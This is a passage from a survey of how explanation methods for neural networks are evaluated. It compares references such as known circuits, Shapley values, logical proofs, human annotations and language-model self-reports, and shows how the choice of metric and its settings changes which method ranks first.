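| Node attribution patching, IG | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |

The methods' ranking on the known circuit only partly matches their ranking on real models. Without the random scores, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.65 for Qwen, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.62 for Llama, but −0.03 for GPT-2. These correlations are rough because they compare only seven to ten methods. The GPT-2 result depends heavily on activation patching, which ranked first on GPT-2 and last on the known circuit. Without activation patching, the correlation for GPT-2 is 0.35.

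Activation patching measures each edge's effect exactly, so its AUC of 0.28 is surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of removing several together. The known circuit also comes from a single model, so a method's AUC could depend heavily on that model's peculiarities.

How well a method's small circuits work barely affects its CMD, because most of the area comes from large circuits. This is a weakness, since small circuits are easier to understand. If a method's circuits failed completely with up to 2% of the edges and worked perfectly with 5% or more, its CMD would be about 0.03, level with some of the best scores on GPT-2.

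*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well on this benchmark.

### Two scores on the same models

The comparison in MIB changes both the model and the score, so either could explain the mismatch. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) computed both scores on the same 16 models with known circuits, most of them from InterpBench. The table covers the six methods they fitted separately to each model. One is their adaptation of PGExplainer, which trains a small network to choose edges that preserve the model's output. For the precision scores, a method may choose no more edges than the known circuit contains.

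| Method | Mean AUC | Mean CMD | Median precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.708 |
| EAP-IG | 0.949 | 0.054 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.896 | 0.168 | 0.600 |
| PGExplainer | 0.879 | 0.105 | 0.500 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.847 | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.819 | 0.138 | 0.500 |

The rankings by AUC and CMD have a Spearman correlation of only 0.43. Edge-based probing is second on CMD and fifth on AUC. Tan and colleagues point out that a set of edges can preserve a model's behaviour without containing the edges of the known circuit, just as a network can solve a task without using the planted feature. The choice of score could therefore account for much of the mismatch in MIB.

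A method can also have a high AUC but identify a poor circuit. Suppose a network has 1,000 edges, 50 of them in the circuit, and a method ranks 50 wrong edges first and the 50 right ones next. Each circuit edge ranks above 900 of the 950 edges outside the circuit, so the AUC is 0.95, but none of the top 50 edges are in the circuit. The networks in this test have a similar proportion of edges in the circuit, with a median of 5.7%.

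The ranking also depends on how the evaluator draws the ROC curve, as it did for the tiny transformer. The AUCs in the table use every threshold a method provides, and ACDC has the highest median, at 0.979. When Tan and colleagues instead used ten fixed circuit sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median, and PGExplainer's median rose from 0.887 to 0.950.

Their main proposal is a graph network that learns from 25 models with known circuits and then predicts the circuits of new ones. The idea is that edges interact. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of patching two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of patching both, the interaction is

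$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2.$$

As with redundant features, patching redundant edges one at a time shows no effect, so only $\delta_{12}$ reveals them. The graph network's median AUC was 0.946 with the fixed sizes, and 0.926 when Tan and colleagues stopped it from passing information between edges. But its median precision was 0.534, below that of ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, so it isn't yet better than those methods at picking out the circuit.

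### Circuits found by hand

Before these benchmarks, researchers usually scored automated methods against circuits that other researchers had found by hand in trained models. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC and reported that, by this comparison, ACDC and subnetwork probing recover most of a circuit.

*IBCircuit* (2026) still counts a component of GPT-2 Small as correct if it belongs to the circuit from earlier work. Its method outperformed the others on indirect object identification but did worse than ACDC on the "greater-than" task. The paper suggests that the second task was harder to learn because many outputs are correct. Another possibility is that the hand-found circuit is incomplete, so some correctly identified components would be counted as errors, as happens with incomplete human annotations.

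Gupta and colleagues object that hand-found circuits are not completely faithful, so nobody can guarantee that the model uses them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. It also cites a warning that moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict faithfulness. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports overlap and behavioural recovery separately because they need not agree.

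The choice of reference has affected at least one conclusion. ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well against hand-found circuits, but ACDC did clearly better on InterpBench. Mistakes in the hand-found circuits could have hidden a real difference, or the small gradients in InterpBench could have exaggerated it.

A list of edges also leaves out what each component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds descriptions of 163 components to 84 InterpBench-style circuits, so evaluators can also check verbal explanations.

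### Models that report their own weights

A language model can also be asked to explain its own decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, preferences that nobody could guess and compared the models' reports with them. The preferences belonged to 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and Macbeth chose the condo with the larger sum

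$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i a_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the attribute's value on a common scale.

The experiment had four steps.

1. Train each model further on 50 choices per character, without ever showing it the weights.
2. Have it make 50 new choices per character, and estimate the weights behind them by logistic regression. These learned weights are the reference.
3. In separate conversations, ask it ten times per character how heavily it is weighting each attribute, and average the answers.
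4. Correlate the reported weights with the learned weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested preferences that the models already had, for 100 new characters.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights and intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reports of the original models, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
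| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after training on reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense can't explain the later accuracy. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their own choices, because they didn't see those choices when they reported.

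The scores of 0.74 and 0.75 are better than they look, because Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the intended weights but scored the reports against the learned ones. A model that reported every intended weight exactly would have scored only 0.84 or 0.87.

A correlation of 0.54 doesn't require precise knowledge of the weights. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reported only "for" or "against" for each attribute, and was right 81% of the time, would get the same correlation. If it was right 93% of the time, the correlation would be 0.74. The correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that the models give accurate quantitative descriptions. Comparing the reported and actual sizes of the weights, only for attributes where the model got the sign right, would be more informative.

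### Does the report come from the decision process?

The reference in this experiment describes the model's choices, not the computation behind them. Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may not have introspected at all, because training on choices could also have taught them to give matching reports. The experiment also tested only decisions that involve weighing several attributes.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, not merely use them. They say Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for inference from the input, but that the reports could still come from stored knowledge about the preferences.

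Other experiments did not meet the first condition. In one, language models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal states. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could do as well or better using only two names from the prompt. On one set of labels for Gemma-3, the classifier's accuracy was 0.57 and the model's was 0.48.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the preference experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to make the right choices, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and intended weights. But only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately. The 4 and 8 billion parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and nobody has explained why.

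Accurate reports also came later in training than accurate weights. In a tuned version of the largest model, the correlation between learned and intended weights was 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but the correlation between reported and learned weights was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. These scores average a separate correlation for each character, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled all the attributes, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

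Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether choices and reports share a cause. They trained small add-on modules for new characters in pairs, one on the 1,000-step model and one on the 3,000-step model. For each module they computed two attributions, one for its effect on choices and one for its effect on reports, and measured the cosine similarity between them. Neither attribution serves as the reference, because the question is whether the same weights produce both outputs.

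Across 32 pairs, the average similarity was 0.34 for the modules that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36. A further test supports the idea of a shared cause. When the researchers switched on only the parts of a module that mattered most for one task, the accurate modules needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their effect on the other task.

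The two groups overlap, so the similarity score can't show whether a particular model's reports come from its decision process. The comparison is also confounded because every accurate module is built on the 3,000-step model and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step model. Some of the difference may therefore come from the underlying model instead of the accuracy of the reports. Pairs of accurate and inaccurate modules on several independently trained models would help separate these effects.

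Researchers have also begun training models to report their internals directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, even more capable ones. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report signals such as a neuron's activation, and changes those signals during training so that a correct report must reflect the change. This improved the reports, and the improvement carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training.

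## Why no single reference has won general agreement

Reviewers keep finding no common standard for evaluating explanation methods. In *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022) examined fifteen literature surveys and found no generally accepted criteria for comparing methods, and no threshold at which a score counts as good enough. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) still lists the lack of scientific consensus among the main difficulties. He cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5% explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation, and complains that researchers constantly introduce new methods but do too little to assess their usefulness.

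Each of the seven kinds of reference has weaknesses that come from the way it works, so more effort would help but wouldn't lead to general agreement on any one of them.

### Five requirements

A reference that everyone could accept would have to reflect what the model computes. It would also have to be unique, so that careful evaluators arrive at the same one, and feasible to compute for the models people use in practice. It shouldn't favour any of the methods it judges, and it should answer the user's question.

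| Reference | Reflects the model | Unique | Computable for models in real use | Neutral between methods | Answers the user's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Yes for a fixed model, less so with retraining | Only for a given value function and population | Only with few features or for special types of model | No, favours methods with the same value function | If she wants to divide the output among the features |
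| Logical proofs | Yes, for every possible input | No, one prediction can have many sufficient sets | Only for small and medium-sized models | No, favours rules over weights | If she wants to know what guarantees the prediction |
| Transparent models | Yes | No, coefficients and contributions differ | No, the model has to be simple | No, coefficients favour slopes and contributions favour SHAP | Only indirectly, since her own model is a different one |
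| Planted features | Only if the network uses them | Partly, since the location is clear but the shares of credit may not be | Yes, but only on altered or artificial data | Partly, since references based on removal favour similar methods | If she wants to know whether a method can expose a shortcut |
| Human annotations | No | No, annotators differ | Yes, at a cost in labour | No, favours methods that outline objects | If she wants to know whether an explanation looks right to people |
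| Agreement among methods | Not necessarily | No, depends on which methods take part | Yes | No, favours the largest family of methods | Only if all the methods address it |
| Language models with known internals | Mostly | Partly, since the circuit can depend on how one removes an edge | No, the models are small and built for the purpose | Partly, since methods that remove edges in the same way do better | If she wants to know which components do the work |

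No row meets all five requirements. Logical proofs, transparent models and known circuits reflect their models well, but evaluators can obtain them only for models that are small, simple or specially built. Annotations and agreement are available for almost any network, but neither necessarily matches what the network computes. This trade-off is hard to avoid because only perfect knowledge of the model would give a true reference, as Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*.

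Neutrality also conflicts with the other requirements. Any rule for computing a reference from a network is itself an explanation method, so methods that follow a similar rule score better against that reference. Annotations avoid this problem only because they don't depend on the network, and they have their own bias.

Faster solvers and better sampling could improve the entries on computability. They wouldn't make a reference unique or change the question it answers.

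### Four answers for one decision

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job ($x_1$), a guarantor ($x_2$) or both, so the model is $f = x_1 \text{ OR } x_2$. One applicant has both, so her input is (1, 1), and the baseline input is (0, 0).

- If we remove one feature at a time, the bank still approves the loan. Neither removal changes the output, so the attributions are (0, 0).
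- For the exact Shapley values, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5).
- Logic gives two sufficient sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, because either feature guarantees approval.
- A loan officer who looks at the job first, and marks only that, gives (1, 0).

We can compare a list of numbers with the sufficient sets by writing the sets as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and measuring the distance to the nearer one. The table shows the Euclidean distances for four possible explanations.

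| Explanation | From one-at-a-time removal | From exact Shapley values | From the nearer sufficient set | From the annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 1.41 |

A method that returns (0.5, 0.5) is at distance 0 from the Shapley values and 0.71 from every other reference. The explanation (0, 1) is at distance 0 from the logic-based reference, but its distance from the annotation is the largest in the table.

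These references differ because each describes something different about the decision, not because any of them contains a computing error. Removal shows whether the applicant would have lost the loan without one of the features, Shapley values divide the credit for the approval between the features, and the sufficient sets show which features would have been enough. The annotation shows what a loan officer would point to. The removal and Shapley results also depend on the baseline input. If we compare her with an applicant who already has a guarantor, (0, 1), the baseline output is already 1, and removal and Shapley values both give (0, 0).

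### Disagreements that computation could settle

An evaluator can often use more computation to find out why two explanations differ. KernelSHAP with 25 samples may be far from the exact Shapley values, but adding samples shrinks the gap. Moving the normalising step to the right place removed DeepLIFT's large error in Captum. But in the loan example, more computation does not reduce the distance of 0.71 between removal and Shapley values.

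A logical reference also depends on which inputs the evaluator wants its guarantee to cover, even when the solver's answers are exact. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) checked explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchor against logical proofs, with and without background knowledge that rules out impossible inputs. On average, more explanations were correct with the background knowledge, because a guarantee that covers fewer inputs can need fewer features. In that case, correctness was generally above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME.

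Other disagreements concern facts about the network that nobody has established yet, such as whether it recognises an empty circle by its outline or its middle. An experiment that changes the outline and the middle separately could settle this, but running the explanation method with more samples won't.

### The same methods under different scores

On real photographs, evaluators usually can't separate these causes, but they can measure how much the ranking of methods depends on the score. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) applied eight explanation methods to ResNet-50, an image network, using ImageNet photographs. One of their scores, the pointing game, uses boxes that people drew around the objects, while the others measure how the network responds to changes in the image. The table gives each method's rank, calculated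 from the published scores. AdaSISE is related to RISE but takes its masks from inside the network, and TAME trains an extra component to produce heatmaps.

| Method | Pointing game | Deletion | Insertion | Average Drop | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AdaSISE | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| TAME | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
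| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Integrated gradients ranks first on the deletion metric and second to last on every other metric. The deletion and Average Drop rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.74, so switching from one to the other largely reverses the order of the methods.

Much of this conflict has to do with how finely a heatmap is drawn. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by the heatmap, so a heatmap with only a few bright pixels blacks out most of the picture. When Vandersmissen and Oramas blurred the heatmaps from integrated gradients, which added no information about the network, the average drop in confidence improved greatly, from 97% to 45%, but the deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134.

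Vandersmissen and Oramas also report that, for individual images, higher insertion scores go with lower deletion scores, and they conclude that the two tests imply opposite notions of a good explanation. But a high insertion score and a low deletion score are both good, so taken literally, this correlation would mean the tests agree. The ranks in the table are clearer evidence that they conflict. Pointing game scores were almost uncorrelated with the others, and Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against the pointing game because finding the object is not the same as explaining the prediction.

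Which method scores better also depends on the dataset. In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) ran 14 methods on eight image datasets and found mostly low correlations between different metrics. They also compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP was better for 60% to 80% of the images on most metrics. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT was better for most images on almost all metrics. A result from one dataset is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the metric stays the same.

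Two metrics can disagree even if both are meant to measure faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues compared three explanation methods on a network that recognises digits pasted onto photographs. The plain gradient ranked first on one faithfulness score and last on the other.

Variants of a single metric agree more closely than different metrics do. Vandersmissen and Oramas varied how the deletion and insertion tests replace pixels, and found correlations between 0.78 and 0.97 among the variants. Gevaert and colleagues also found mostly high correlations between variants of the same metric, although one was as low as 0.54. Even when the correlation is high, two explanation methods with similar scores can swap ranks, and this can change which method ranks first.

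### Choosing the settings to get a result

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed how an author could exploit this. They used a deletion test with three settings: how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to normalise the attributions. The options they considered, all common in published work, gave 18 combinations, which they searched for settings that would favour a chosen method over its rivals.

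The table shows the results on 500 small chest X-rays, where a lower score is better.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No method (usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 | LRP |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 | LRP |
| Plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 | Plain gradient |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 | KernelSHAP |

Each method can win, and a reader who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect that other settings change the winner. However, the gap between the plain gradient and KernelSHAP is only about 0.4 in the last two rows, and the table gives no margin of error. The chest X-rays were also the only dataset of the four on which each method won with the settings chosen to favour it. On ImageNet and a dataset of clothing pictures, the plain gradient won whichever method the settings were meant to favour.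 On MNIST, LRP won with its own settings, but KernelSHAP did not win with its own.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every plausible combination and averaging the ranks. This takes much more computation, and somebody still has to decide which combinations are plausible. The ranks also depend on which methods are included. Their average ranks look unreliable. The plain gradient has the worst average rank on ImageNet, although it ranked first in all four sets of results printed for that dataset. They also give LRP an average of 0.26 with a standard deviation of zero. This is impossible, because a standard deviation of zero means that every rank was the same, and the only ranks on their scale are 0, 0.33 and 0.67.

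Wickstrøm and colleagues consider tests against a marked region harder to manipulate because they usually have at most one setting. Measuring distance to Shapley values lacks this advantage, since the evaluator has to choose a value function, a way of handling signs, a scale and a formula.

### Defining correctness first

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues propose defining what "correct" means before building a method. They blame the present disorder on researchers who start from an algorithm. LIME's creators, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm itself serves as the definition of importance, and its output can't be wrong by that definition.

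Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state what a user may conclude from an explanation, and under which assumptions. The researchers should then derive a testable criterion from this, and check methods against it both mathematically and on data with a known answer. Their example is the statistical association property. A method has this property if a feature that it marks as important is always statistically related to the outcome:

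$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

They argue that existing axioms are useful sanity checks but don't define correctness. The loan example supports this. Under the "sensitivity" axiom for integrated gradients, a feature must get credit if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline input and the predictions differ. A feature the model doesn't depend on must get none. The applicant differs from the baseline in two features, and the model depends on both, so neither rule applies and all four explanations pass.

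The statistical association property doesn't narrow the choice either. If having a job and having a guarantor are both related to repayment, all four explanations satisfy it, including (0, 0), which marks neither as important.

Haufe and colleagues also claim that every common purpose of explanations requires this property, including checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic such as gender. This claim is too strong, because an auditor looking for a forbidden column needs to know that the model reads it, even if only to cancel noise. But Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the fruit shop, a heavier basket doesn't change the calculated weight of the fruit, but a wrongly recorded basket weight does. Whether the shop's formula "uses" the basket's weight depends on which of these changes we mean.

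This is a good argument for formal definitions, but it also shows that they won't produce a single reference, since Haufe and colleagues expect different definitions of correctness for different uses.

### Evaluating the evaluations

Hedström and colleagues test the metrics themselves, using a framework called MetaQuantus. A metric's score should stay nearly the same after a small change to the input or the network's weights that doesn't alter the prediction, and should differ clearly after a disruptive change, such as randomising the weights.

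Neither check needs a reference explanation, so evaluators can run both on any network. The checks could show when a metric's scores are mostly noise, and could help evaluators choose settings for reasons other than getting the result they want.

Hedström and colleagues accept that they can measure only a metric's reliability (whether it gives consistent scores), not its validity (whether it measures what it should). A score based on the distance from (1, 0) could be stable under small changes and respond strongly to large ones, and so could a score based on the distance from (0, 0). Both might pass, and the evaluator would still not know which score to use for the loan applicant.

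### Reporting several references together

If no single reference is sufficient, an evaluator can report distances to several. Stefanowski recommends using more than one metric, along with carefully planned studies of human users. Reporting several scores makes it harder to hide a bad result and lets readers find the score that matters for their purpose.

Conflicting scores are hard to reconcile, and averaging them is a poor solution. In the loan example, the mean of (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.17), which isn't the answer to any of the questions behind them. An average over metrics can also count one idea twice. In the ranking of eight methods, insertion and Average Drop have a correlation of 0.93, so together they outweigh deletion.

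Stefanowski describes a more careful approach from his group's work on counterfactual explanations. It collects explanations from several methods and discards any for which another explanation is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining explanations form the Pareto front. Applying this rule to the eight image methods removes only Grad-CAM and TAME, because RISE beats both on all five scores. The other six stay, including SmoothGrad, which came last on three scores.

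When the Pareto front is too large, Stefanowski's group picks the explanation closest to an imaginary one with the best value on every criterion, which again requires choosing a distance. Vandersmissen and Oramas are more pessimistic, calling their results generally inconclusive and saying that this makes it difficult to rank explanations by a combination of metrics.

### Letting the use decide

The remaining option is to choose a reference for each use instead of searching for a general one. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps a member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. An evaluator who accepts this definition has to name the group, the context and the goal before choosing a reference.

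Choosing the reference to fit the question works well for the loan. An applicant who fears losing her job wants to know whether the bank would still have approved her without it, so removal is the right reference. Someone about to apply wants to know what would be enough for approval, which calls for the sufficient sets. An analyst who wants to divide the credit for thousands of approvals between jobs and guarantors needs numbers that add up, as Shapley values do.

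Schuster and Boge also think the right explanation depends on its purpose. The most faithful account of a network is a complete description, which nobody could follow, so every usable explanation leaves something out. A researcher looking for a fault needs more detail than someone deciding whether to trust one prediction. Schuster and Boge recommend separate benchmarks for separate domains, and quote a critic who says that benchmarks built around a method's own goals become "advertisement space rather than an objective standard for comparison".

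The target group can matter as much as the task. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photographs of animals without knowing which method had produced them. People with experience of explanation methods showed a stronger preference for ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with learned examples. Those without it preferred ACE, which looks for concepts in the data. These preferences don't show which method was more faithful.

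Löfström and colleagues suggest a measure that could apply to many uses. They call it appropriate trust, meaning how well people can use the explanations to tell a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Users need this ability, but Löfström and colleagues found no accepted threshold for it either. The measure also doesn't test faithfulness, because a system that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would score very well.

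Choosing a reference according to how the explanation will be used also has drawbacks. Every new use needs its own benchmark, and the developer of a general method may not know who will use it. The requirement of provable correctness can't be met for most large networks. A researcher could also compute the distances to several references and then name the use that favors her method, which would give her the same freedom as the 18 combinations of settings. She can rule this out by publishing the use, the reference and the distance measure before she runs the comparison.
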